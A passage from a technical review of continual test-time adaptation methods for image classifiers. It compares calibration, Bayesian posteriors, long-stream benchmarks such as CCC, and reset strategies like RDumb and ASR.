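TENT's NLL on CIFAR100-C is 7.11, far worse than the frozen model's 2.49 and worse than the 4.61 of a uniform guess over 100 classes. Together with TENT's error rate, this implies that on misclassified images it gave the true class a typical (geometric mean) probability below 1 in 6,000. A confidence threshold would be of little use with such a model. On ImageNet-C, where TENT did not collapse, both of its scores were better than those of the statistics-only control.

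The NLL and the Brier score both penalize overconfidence, so PETAL's good scores can't be explained by saying that it forces predictions to be overconfident, as Lyu and colleagues do. A two-class model with PETAL's CIFAR100-C error rate of 31.5% and the same confidence in every prediction would score best on both measures if that confidence were 68.5%, its accuracy. Raising the confidence to 95% would worsen the NLL from 0.62 to 0.98 and the Brier score from 0.43 to 0.57. PETAL matched VCoTTA's NLL on CIFAR100-C even though its error rate was about three percentage points higher, so its probabilities were probably more informative than VCoTTA's, given its accuracy.

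Checking whether the stated probabilities can be trusted requires a measure of calibration separate from accuracy, and the first version of the VCoTTA paper reports none. A common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. A model can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a model that gives every class 10% on every image in a balanced ten-class stream is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish one image from another.

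The published numbers do allow a rough test. If a model's probabilities are correct, its expected Brier score on an image is $1-\sum_c p_c^2$, which is at most $1-p_{\max}^2$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of its top class. The average of $p_{\max}$ then equals the accuracy, so a perfectly calibrated model with error rate $e$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Brier}\;\le\;1-(1-e)^2=e(2-e).$$

TENT scored 1.08 on CIFAR100-C, above its limit of 0.85, and the frozen model scored 0.75 on CIFAR10-C, above its limit of 0.68. Both must therefore be miscalibrated, and since both have a worse NLL than a uniform guess, they are overconfident. CoTTA, PETAL and VCoTTA stay under the limit on all three datasets, which is necessary for good calibration but doesn't prove it.

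### Bayesian networks under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared Bayesian and other ways of estimating uncertainty under distribution shift, using networks frozen after training. The study used 16 kinds of corruption at five severities, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The table shows the median scores over these versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet NLL | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet ECE |
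|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.120 | 0.425 | 0.127 | 2.912 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.871 | 0.392 | 0.049 | 2.837 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Dropout | 0.771 | 0.349 | 0.034 | 3.046 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Variational, whole network | 0.823 | 0.363 | 0.064 | – | – | – |
| Variational, last layer | 1.158 | 0.431 | 0.135 | 3.504 | 0.766 | 0.106 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.653 | 0.299 | 0.037 | 2.446 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

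Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing all the logits by one constant, chosen on held-out labelled data. The dropout method switches off random units at prediction time and averages the predictions from several passes. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks, as BACS does, but does not adapt the networks.

Variational inference over the whole network improved all three CIFAR-10 scores compared with an ordinary network, so a distribution over weights can help under shift. But the ensemble did better still, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave no such gain at medium or high severity, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. Averaging also gave the largest improvement in BACS.

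Ovadia and colleagues report no whole-network variational result for ImageNet because they found the method hard to get working at that scale. Even for CIFAR-10, they had to remove batch normalization and make only one layer in each residual branch variational. VCoTTA starts from a trained network, which may make the task easier, but its success on ImageNet-C then depends on a step that their 2019 study did not test. Small datasets are also a poor guide, since the variational network outperformed every other method, including the ensemble, on shifted handwritten digits, but that ranking did not carry over to the other datasets.

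Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and mild corruptions but fell behind other methods on more severe ones, because a constant fitted to the old conditions is of little use under the new ones. In another test, on bacterial DNA, the stream included sequences from species absent from training. When the best method's stated confidence was at least 90%, it was right less than 65% of the time.

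### When more exact inference does worse

Even a more faithful posterior than variational inference provides can do worse than ordinary training on corrupted images. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow sampling method mentioned earlier, to get close to the exact posterior. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the averaged network was over five percentage points more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way. On the most strongly pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

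The simplest case involves handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black in every training picture. A unit in the first layer computes

$$z=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_i w_i x_i+b\Big),$$

so a weight $w_k$ attached to a pixel with $x_k=0$ never affects a prediction. The likelihood doesn't depend on $w_k$, and with an independent prior Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w_k\mid D)=p(w_k).$$

Each sampled network therefore has a random value for this weight. Ordinary training includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes $w_k$ to zero because fitting the data does not require any other value. Izmailov and colleagues call the result of this training the maximum a-posteriori (MAP) solution, the most probable setting of the weights.

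Suppose fog or noise raises 100 such pixels to a brightness of 0.5, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. The pixels add nothing to the unit's input in the MAP network. In the sampled networks, they add a random amount with standard deviation $0.5\times0.1\times\sqrt{100}=0.5$. Averaging over many samples would cancel this noise in a linear model, but the unit passes positive sums and outputs zero for negative ones. If the unit receives only this noise, its average output is about 0.2 instead of zero, and the later layers have never received such a signal.

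The problem extends to any linear relation that holds throughout the training data. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data determine $w_1+w_2$ but not $w_1-w_2$, which affects the output once noise makes the pixels differ. Convolutional layers have the same problem with relations inside the small patches they process. Noise breaks those relations but shifting an image does not, and Bayesian networks did worst on noise and comparatively well on shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

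Variational inference with independent Gaussians partly avoids the problem because it approximates the posterior less accurately. It cannot make $w_1-w_2$ uncertain while keeping $w_1+w_2$ precise, so it gives both weights narrow distributions. The distribution it gives the weight on a pixel that is always black can still match the prior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the three approaches on corrupted digits with a small fully connected network.

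| Accuracy | MAP | Independent Gaussians | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

These accuracies show that a posterior can be faithful to the training data and still predict poorly on other data. A more accurate posterior for VCoTTA, with correlations between the weights, would therefore not necessarily make it more reliable. The accuracies don't show whether the near-exact posterior's confidence was low when it failed.

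VCoTTA avoids the worst of this by predicting with the mean weights, so random draws never reach its output, although they do affect the student during training. If a pixel was black in all the source images, the warm-up leaves the standard deviation of that pixel's weight at the initial value the engineer chose, and that value determines how freely the weight can move on the test stream.

PETAL has the reverse problem. It uses a SWAG posterior, which Izmailov and colleagues expect to have very little spread for weights that were never used on the source data, because the penalty on large weights has shrunk them by late in training. PETAL then resists changes to these weights as if the source data had determined them precisely. This protects the network from noise in formerly black pixels, but it also hinders adaptation that requires changing those weights.

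The main remedy from Izmailov and colleagues is a prior, EmpCov, whose spread in the first layer follows the training inputs:

$$p(w)=\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A pixel that never varies contributes nothing to $\Sigma$, so its weight has a prior variance of only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the random amount in the example above shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05. EmpCov improved accuracy under most shifts and made the Bayesian network competitive with an ensemble, but the network still did worse than MAP on images with altered contrast. A second prior, which limits the sum of the weights, targets corruptions that change the average brightness. Of two simpler ideas, a heavy-tailed prior did not fix the problem, and artificially sharpening the posterior helped with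 some kinds of noise but not much overall.

Both new priors are meant to improve robustness before adaptation starts. During CTTA, the covariance of the inputs changes with the conditions. An unlabelled foggy image can show that a pixel now varies, but not how the network should respond.

### Checking confidence without a distribution over weights

The easiest check uses a model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy, which works only if the probabilities are calibrated. In the toy classifier, average confidence before adaptation is 74%, which implies 26% error, and the actual error is 25%. After three updates, average confidence is 81%, so a monitor based on confidence would show error falling to 19% when it has actually doubled to 50%.

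A guarantee therefore requires labels, or an assumption that ties some label-free signal to the error rate. A small random sample of labels is enough for a basic one. Suppose that an operator records the model's predictions over some period, draws $n$ of the images at random and has people label them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the sample's error rate exceeds the true error rate for the period by more than

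$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

is at most $\delta$. With 200 labels and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 8.7 percentage points. If the operator tolerates 20% error and raises an alarm only when the sample shows more than 28.7%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model adapted, because the predictions are already fixed when the sample is drawn.

Repeated checks require a wider margin, since each one is another chance of a false alarm. Keeping the total chance at 5% over 50 checks requires $\delta=0.001$ for each, which widens the margin to 13.1 points with 200 labels per check. The checks could still detect TENT's collapse on CIFAR100-C, but they would probably miss the slower decline on CIFAR10-C. They would also use 10,000 labels in total, and an operator with that many might prefer to train on them.

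Another approach changes the training objective so that it pushes the model less strongly towards high confidence. A simple conservative version of entropy minimization ignores any image on which the model already has more than 80% confidence. In the toy stream, this removes truck A from the first update and reduces the step from 0.31 to 0.10. The remaining step still points towards "truck" because it comes from the misread car C, and the model labels everything a truck after nine updates instead of three. Limiting confidence this way delays the failure and stops C's wrong score from growing once it passes the limit, but it doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

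In *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (September 2026), Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that entropy and Bayesian estimates are both limited because they measure only how the changing model reacts to the changing stream, with no stable reference from the source data. Their method, DIPTTA, uses a small set of labelled synthetic images as that reference.

Two nested loops produce the synthetic images before deployment. The inner loop trains a copy of the source model on them. The outer loop measures that copy's loss on real source images and adjusts the synthetic pixels to reduce it. The result is a compact substitute for the training set, and optional constraints keep the synthetic images from resembling real ones too closely.

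For every batch during adaptation, DIPTTA passes these images through the current student and averages the features within each class to get class prototypes. A contrastive loss then pulls each new image's features towards the prototype of its pseudo-label and away from the other prototypes. Earlier methods stored prototypes computed once by the source model, which stop matching the features as the network changes.

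A wrong pseudo-label would pull an image towards the wrong prototype, so DIPTTA gives uncertain images less weight. It judges uncertainty with the help of a source anchor $z_s$ derived from the synthetic images:

$$p(y\mid x_t,z_s,\theta)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x_t,\theta)\;p(z_s\mid y,x_t,\theta).$$

The first factor is the model's ordinary prediction, and the second measures how well each label fits the source anchor. If the model gives car C a 60% probability of being a truck, but "car" fits the anchor twice as well as "truck", the combined probability of "truck" drops to 43%.

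Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, especially under severe shifts, but their description of the uncertainty estimate as unbiased is too strong. The synthetic images stay fixed, but the student that turns them into features changes, so an error in the student can affect both the new image and the anchor. The anchors also represent source conditions, so a student can classify all of them correctly and still misclassify cars in fog. Their labels do make one failure easy to detect, because a student that has begun to classify everything as a truck will also mislabel the synthetic cars.

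## What happens on very long and repeating streams

The standard CIFAR stream has 150,000 images and ends after 750 updates. A camera sending the model one image per second would pass that point in less than two days. Suppose adaptation lowers a model's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points per 1,000 updates. The model would lose 20 points over 100,000 updates, but only 0.15 points over the standard stream, which is too small a loss to notice when accuracy varies by tens of points between corruptions.

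A method that beats the frozen network on a long stream can still do worse than it on a longer one. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested ETA, a version of EATA without its penalty on weight changes, on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with 50,000 images each. ETA's accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 18.0% for the frozen network. On streams ten times as long and of roughly similar difficulty, ETA's accuracy was 1.1%, compared with 17.3% for the frozen network.

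### The CCC benchmark

Those longer streams come from Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark that Press and colleagues built to expose failures that develop slowly. Every image has two corruptions, and over the stream one weakens in small steps as the other strengthens. To control the difficulty, they measured a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for every combination of corruptions and severities, then chose sequences along which that accuracy stays nearly constant. It is about 34% on CCC-Easy, 17% on CCC-Medium and 2% on CCC-Hard. If an adapting model's accuracy falls steadily, harder images are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

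Each level has nine runs, one for each combination of three speeds of change and three corruption orders. Each run has 7.5 million images, which gives about 117,000 updates with batches of 64. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better.

| Method | ImageNet-C, 750,000 images | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
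| TENT | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA nearly doubles the frozen model's accuracy on the shorter stream but falls below it at every level of CCC, even though it randomly restores weights. Press and colleagues call any model less accurate than the frozen one "collapsed", a broader definition than one that covers only models predicting a few classes.

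RDumb is a deliberately simple baseline that trains with ETA's loss and resets all weights to the source model's after every 1,000 updates. It had the highest accuracy on every stream, although its lead over EATA on CCC-Easy and CCC-Hard was only about one point, similar to the variation between runs.

Resetting works because ETA adapts quickly. On corruptions held out for tuning, its accuracy peaked after about 200 updates and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A model that resets every 1,000 updates is therefore near its peak accuracy most of the time. In the tuning test, accuracy varied only between 46.0% and 46.7% for reset intervals from 500 to 2,000 updates. With resets every 125 updates, it dropped to 42.1% because each reset came before the model had finished adapting.

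### PeTTA on repeating streams

Hoang and colleagues, whose Gaussian model of collapse we discussed earlier, used streams that repeat the same corruptions 20 times to test whether a model does as well on the last visit as on the first. The images are the same on each visit, so a lasting rise in error must come from adaptation. They also arranged the images so that a few classes dominate each batch. The next table gives error rates on ImageNet-C.

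| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| EATA | 60.4% | 79.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 68.3% | 68.4% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 63.6% | 69.6% | 79.8% | 99.9% |
| ROID | 62.7% | 62.5% | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| PeTTA | 65.3% | 59.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% |

RoTTA is a student-teacher method with a small, class-balanced memory of recent images. Its error fell until the third visit, then rose. TRIBE, which uses three networks for self-training, was still better than the frozen model at visit 10, but its error reached 96.5% at visit 12, so a test of ten visits would have missed this failure. CoTTA had 98.6% error on the first visit, so its failure here was due more to the uneven classes than to the length of the stream.

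PeTTA builds on RoTTA and adjusts its own caution as it adapts. For each class $y$, it keeps a running mean $\hat\mu_y$ of the features of images with that pseudo-label. It compares this with the mean $\mu_y^0$ and the diagonal covariance $\Sigma_y^0$ of the class's features on source images:

$$\gamma_y = 1-\exp\!\big(-(\hat\mu_y-\mu_y^0)^\top(\Sigma_y^0)^{-1}(\hat\mu_y-\mu_y^0)\big).$$

The divergence $\gamma_y$ is 0 when the means agree and approaches 1 as they separate. PeTTA averages it over the classes predicted in the batch to get $\bar\gamma$, then sets

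$$\lambda=\bar\gamma\,\lambda_0,\qquad \alpha=(1-\bar\gamma)\,\alpha_0 .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the student's weights near the source model's, and $\alpha$ is the fraction by which the teacher moves towards the student. If 100 features each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, $\gamma_y$ is 0.63. The penalty then has 63% of its full strength, and the teacher moves at 37% of its normal rate. PeTTA also uses an anchor loss, the cross-entropy between the source model's predictions and the student's, which penalizes differences between them.

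Because the divergence uses only the means, it could miss a collapse in which features bunch together around the source mean. It can also give a false alarm, rising when fog changes the features even though the network's weights haven't changed. Still, in Hoang and colleagues' ablations, $\bar\gamma$ rose quickly to its maximum in every version that collapsed.

PeTTA needs feature statistics from a sample of source images, which can be unlabelled. Its error was also stable on CIFAR10-C, staying between 22.3% and 24.3% over 20 visits, while RoTTA's rose from 24.6% to 70.3%. TRIBE had a lower average error than PeTTA over those 20 visits, at 17.5%, but deteriorated when the researchers extended the test to 40 visits.

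PeTTA's reported advantage over RDumb is less certain. On ImageNet-C, PeTTA averaged 60.5% error and RDumb 72.8%, but Hoang and colleagues reset RDumb after every 1,000 images, whereas Press and colleagues reset it after every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. When RDumb was reset after each full visit of 75,000 images, much closer to the original interval, its error was 67.6%. On CIFAR100-C, resetting after every visit brought RDumb's error to 35.4%, almost level with PeTTA's 35.1%. These versions of RDumb also used RoTTA's updates instead of ETA's.

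Whether PeTTA or RDumb is more accurate on CCC depends on who runs the test. Hoang and colleagues measured about 36% accuracy for PeTTA and 25% for RDumb, on a stream where the frozen model had 17%. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured 22.6% for PeTTA and 39.4% for RDumb on CCC-Medium. Their RDumb figure is close to the original 38.9%. The difference in PeTTA's accuracy remains unexplained, but even its higher figure is below RDumb's accuracy with the intended reset interval.

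### Why a fixed pull may not be enough

The PeTTA ablations are directly relevant to Bayesian methods that keep the weights close to a source posterior. The table gives the average error over 20 visits.

| Version | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No weight penalty or anchor loss | 42.6% | 93.4% |
| Fixed weight penalty, $0.1\lambda_0$ | 43.3% | 92.5% |
| Fixed weight penalty, $\lambda_0$ | 42.0% | 92.9% |
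| Adaptive weight penalty | 27.1% | 92.7% |
| Anchor loss only | 25.4% | 68.1% |
| Adaptive penalty and update rate | 23.9% | 75.7% |
| Full PeTTA | 22.8% | 60.5% |

The fixed weight penalty made almost no difference at either strength, and Hoang and colleagues conclude that a constant strength cannot prevent collapse. However, the anchor loss also has a constant strength, and it alone lowered the ImageNet-C error by 25 points. Making the weight penalty adaptive lowered the error by less than one point. Whether the regularization acts on predictions or weights seems to matter at least as much as whether its strength varies.

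These results raise concern about PETAL, because its pull towards the source posterior is fixed and acts on the model's weights. They don't test PETAL directly, since PeTTA measures distance by cosine similarity, which has an upper limit and treats all weights alike. EATA's penalty is closer to PETAL's, because both use squared distances weighted by importance, and EATA ended at 99% error. Adding importance weights to PeTTA's penalty lowered error from 22.8% to 22.6% on CIFAR10-C but raised it from 60.5% to 63.8% on ImageNet-C.

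Strengthening the penalty that pulls the network toward its source weights can lower accuracy. With a vision transformer on CCC-Medium, EATA had 38.5% accuracy at its usual penalty strength, compared with 42.0% for the frozen network. When Press and colleagues doubled the strength, accuracy fell to 16.5%. A penalty that worked as intended would have kept the weights close to their source values and accuracy close to 42.0%. The gradient steps may have overshot, or the importance estimates may have been poor, since Press and colleagues calculated them from the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream instead of from clean images.

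Distance from the source model may also give only a late warning of collapse. When Press and colleagues ran RDumb's update without resets on CCC-Medium, the growth in the weights became apparent only after accuracy had collapsed. They reproduced the pattern with a two-dimensional classifier. Entropy minimization first turned the classifier towards the true difference between the classes, but when there was strong noise in another direction, the classifier later used that noise to make confident predictions. A penalty on distance penalizes the useful part of this path as well as the harmful part.

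The strength of VCoTTA's pull toward the source model varies with the relative confidence of the source and teacher models, not with how far the features have moved. Depending on the sign in its formula, the pull could weaken just as the teacher collapses.

### VCoTTA's loop test

Lyu and colleagues tested VCoTTA by running the CIFAR10-C stream ten times in a row. Most methods improved at first and then got worse, while VCoTTA worsened only slightly. This is encouraging, but the test is small compared with CCC. Ten loops contain 1.5 million images, or 7,500 updates with batches of 200. One CCC run has five times as many images and about 16 times as many updates, and the full benchmark has 27 runs.

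Long tests on CIFAR10-C are also easy to pass. Press and colleagues ran TENT on it for 100 million images, 67 times as many as in the ten loops, and its accuracy never fell below the frozen model's. On CCC-Easy, TENT's accuracy was 3.9%. Passing a long test on CIFAR10-C is therefore weak evidence that a method will stay accurate on ImageNet-scale streams.

Repetition alone can improve accuracy. When Lim and colleagues ran four difficult ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, CoTTA's accuracy rose from 18.8% on the first visit to 37.2% on the last. But in the same study, CoTTA was less accurate than the frozen model on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium. Hoang and colleagues criticize the ten-round test in the CoTTA paper for mixing the classes evenly, which hides failures that appear when a few classes dominate each batch. The same criticism applies to VCoTTA's loops if they used the usual shuffled images.

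### When to reset, and which weights

RDumb resets the model at fixed intervals, whether or not it has degraded. On CCC-Hard, Lim and colleagues found that about 40% of its resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points, and that the model then needed an average of 214 batches to recover. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also criticizes these drops, and reports comparable performance from a method with no reset interval to tune.

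Lim and colleagues replace the timetable with a measure of how concentrated the predictions are. Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), averages the logits over a batch, converts the result into probabilities $\hat p_c$, and calculates

$$C_t=\sum_c \hat p_c\log\hat p_c .$$

$C_t$ is the negative of the entropy, so it rises towards zero as one class dominates. ASR resets when $C_t$ exceeds its own moving average, so it can tolerate a stream whose classes are permanently uneven. It resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and includes more layers the further $C_t$ is above the average. A penalty then pulls important weights back towards an average of their earlier adapted values, to recover some of what the reset erased.

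The table shows accuracy on CCC with three different update rules.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with RDumb's resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |
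| CMF | 49.3% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| CMF with RDumb's resets | 49.0% | 39.9% | 15.0% |

ROID without resets now beats the original RDumb at all three levels, so the 2023 result no longer holds for the best methods. ASR improves on both, by one or two points on CCC-Easy and by much more on CCC-Hard. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on a small part of a held-out CCC-Hard run, which may favour it at that level. ASR also takes 60% more time per batch than ROID. Both the timing of resets and the choice of layers to reset affect accuracy. In an ablation with ROID, full ASR averaged 38.3% accuracy over the three levels, compared with 35.9% with a fixed reset interval and 35.4% when each reset covered the whole network.

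Another experiment shows how prior drift can enter through the recovery penalty. When Lim and colleagues delayed the resets, the model spent longer adapting with damaged weights, and these entered the stored average. The penalty then pulled the weights towards this contaminated average. On the repeating stream, ETA's average accuracy fell from 36.9% with prompt resets to 28.3% with the longer delay, which was lower than the 35.9% it reached without ASR.

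A second method from 2026 uses changes in the predictions as its signal. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, compare the current model's predictions with those of the previous model on the same images. Their label-flip score $F_t$ counts changed labels, weighted by the confidence of the new prediction and its gain in confidence. When the smoothed score climbs quickly from its minimum $F_{\min}$, the method mixes the source weights with the adapted ones:

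$$\theta_t=\lambda_t\,\theta_0+(1-\lambda_t)\,\theta_{t-1},\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{F_t}{F_t+F_{\min}} .$$

If the score is three times its minimum, the source gets 75% of the weight. As long as the scores are positive, the source never gets less than half. The method, ABR, is built on EATA. Its accuracy on the three CCC levels was 51.4%, 43.7% and 12.7%, which is 2.1, 4.8 and 3.1 points above the original RDumb results.

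*RDumb++* tracks the entropy of the predictions and a KL divergence, and resets the model when drift in either indicates that adaptation has become harmful. It scored two to three points higher than RDumb on CCC-Medium. Its nine runs used one million images each, less than a seventh of the full length, so they are weaker evidence about very slow failures.

### A reset compared with a source-weighted prior

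A reset and a source-weighted prior both limit how far the model can move from the source, one abruptly and the other continuously. Suppose wrong pseudo-labels push a weight one step in the same direction at every update. With a reset every 1,000 updates, the weight's distance from its source value climbs to 1,000 steps and then drops to zero, averaging about 500. With a continuous pull that removes 0.2% of the distance at each update, the distance levels off at about 500 steps. This halves the maximum distance, but the weight never returns to its source value while the errors continue.

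The comparison changes if a more distorted model makes more mistakes, so that each update also enlarges the existing drift by 1%. A continuous pull of 0.5% is then too weak to stop the drift from growing without limit, but a pull of 2% keeps it below 100 steps. Resets limit the drift however strong this feedback is, but the limit depends on the interval between them. With 200 updates between resets, the weight moves at most about 630 steps. With 1,000, the limit is around two million steps, which is far too large to protect the model.

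Unlike resetting, a prior can limit false certainty between resets. In the earlier one-number example, a pool with half its weight on the source kept the true value within 1.2 posterior standard deviations of the estimate. Under the plain recursion with a reset every 1,000 updates, the true value would be almost 32 standard deviations away just before each reset. Priors and resets can also be combined. ROID continuously averages its adapted weights with the source model, and adding RDumb's resets raised its accuracy by three points on CCC-Hard and lowered it by less than half a point at the other levels.

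The long-stream comparisons published by Press, Hoang, Lim, Wang and their colleagues don't include VCoTTA, PETAL or any other variational method. The most closely related Bayesian method they include is CMF, Lee and Chang's Kalman filter with a moving anchor. On CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, CMF has almost the same accuracy as ROID, which has a fixed anchor. On CCC-Hard, ROID has 12.5% accuracy and CMF has 0.9%, which is below the frozen model. This fits the earlier concern that a moving anchor can itself follow wrong pseudo-labels.

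Running VCoTTA on CCC-Hard with the source's share of the prior fixed at different values would show how large that share must be, and whether any fixed value is enough.

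## Natural shifts and malicious inputs

Corruption benchmarks apply filters to a fixed set of photographs, but on a real road the vehicles change too. New designs replace old ones over the years, a camera near a port records more trucks than one in a suburb, and consecutive frames show the same vehicle. People can also choose what the camera records, and some may want the classifier to fail. The standard CTTA stream, with its balanced classes and shuffled images, includes none of these conditions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *BP-TTA* that recent methods mostly address drifting inputs and neglect class imbalance.

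### Photographs and satellite images in date order

Schirmer and colleagues, in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, tested STAD, which freezes the feature extractor and tracks class prototypes in the last layer. They trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, using three datasets:

- Yearbook: portraits of American high-school students in two classes, with test years from 1970 to 2013
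- EVIS: images of vehicles and electronic products from Google searches in 10 classes, from 2012 to 2020
- FMoW-Time: satellite images in 62 land-use classes, from 2013 to 2017

In the "mixed" columns below, each batch has a nearly even mix of classes. In the "sorted" columns, the images arrive one class at a time. LAME corrects the output probabilities without changing the network, and T3A recalculates the class prototypes. The figures are accuracies averaged over three training runs.

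| Method | Yearbook, mixed | Yearbook, sorted | EVIS, mixed | EVIS, sorted | FMoW, mixed | FMoW, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 81.3% | 81.3% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Statistics only | 84.5% | 70.5% | 45.7% | 14.5% | 67.6% | 10.1% |
| TENT | 84.5% | 70.5% | 45.7% | 14.5% | 67.9% | 10.2% |
| CoTTA | 84.4% | 66.1% | 46.1% | 14.7% | 68.5% | 10.2% |
| LAME | 81.6% | 82.7% | 56.7% | 69.4% | 68.3% | 83.1% |
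| T3A | 83.5% | 83.5% | 57.6% | 57.3% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| STAD | 85.5% | 84.5% | 56.7% | 62.1% | 68.9% | 86.3% |

In the full comparison, the seven rival methods did worse than the frozen model in 28 of 42 cases. STAD did worse in one of six cases, by 0.07 percentage points. The five rivals that adapt the feature extractor account for 25 of the 28 failures. Schirmer and colleagues searched for the best settings for every rival, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain these failures.

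Most of this damage came from re-estimating the normalization statistics, not from error accumulation. TENT's accuracy is within 0.3 points of the statistics-only control in every column, so training the weights made almost no difference. If a batch contains only one class, subtracting the batch mean removes the features its images share, which are the ones that identify the class.

The methods rank very differently on artificial corruptions. When Schirmer and colleagues gradually raised the severity on CIFAR10-C, CoTTA reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for STAD and 73.5% for the frozen model. CoTTA's lead of about 15 points over the frozen model contrasts with its loss of about 10 points on EVIS. On ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, no method beat the frozen model's 63.2% when the classes were mixed.

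STAD gained 17 points on satellite images when they arrived sorted but nothing when the same images arrived mixed, so the gain depends on their order. Complete sorting is as artificial as perfect mixing. A real stream probably lies between the two, so neither result predicts the accuracy a user would get.

*BayesTTA* (2025) reports similar tests with CLIP, which had no training on these tasks. The satellite stream covers 2002 to 2017 and the portraits 1930 to 2013. The table gives average accuracy for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

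| Method | Satellite, ResNet-50 | Satellite, ViT-B/16 | Portraits, ResNet-50 | Portraits, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 12.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| TENT with resets | 12.5% | 20.6% | 90.7% | 95.7% |
| TENT without resets | 3.5% | 3.6% | 53.3% | 95.8% |
| CoTTA | 1.2% | 2.3% | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| BayesTTA | 15.4% | 23.6% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

Here the damage does build up over the stream, since TENT with resets stays close to unadapted CLIP. TENT also appears to have collapsed completely on the satellite images. Its accuracies for the two architectures match to two decimal places in each of the 13 years from 2005 onwards. Both networks probably gave every image the same label, which would make their accuracy equal to the frequency of that class.

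BayesTTA improved on unadapted CLIP in all four columns, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. These gains are modest, and the published averages come without a spread over repeated runs. An ablation with the ResNet-50 suggests that the class statistics produced nearly all of the gain on satellite images. Removing the step that retrains the image encoder lowered accuracy on those images only from 15.39% to 15.33%, so BayesTTA could have avoided the feedback loop through the encoder with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with artificially altered lighting, however, removing the same step lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 65.5%.

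### Long sequences of text tasks

Error accumulation also affects language models. In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) adapted a multilingual question-answering model to streams of 7 or 11 tasks. The tasks included questions with speech-recognition or typing errors, questions in Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, and reading comprehension. The next table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer on the three 11-task streams, which contain the same tasks in different orders. SAR is a more cautious form of entropy minimization.

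| Method | Standard order | First random order | Second random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 55.9% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| TENT | 36.0% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
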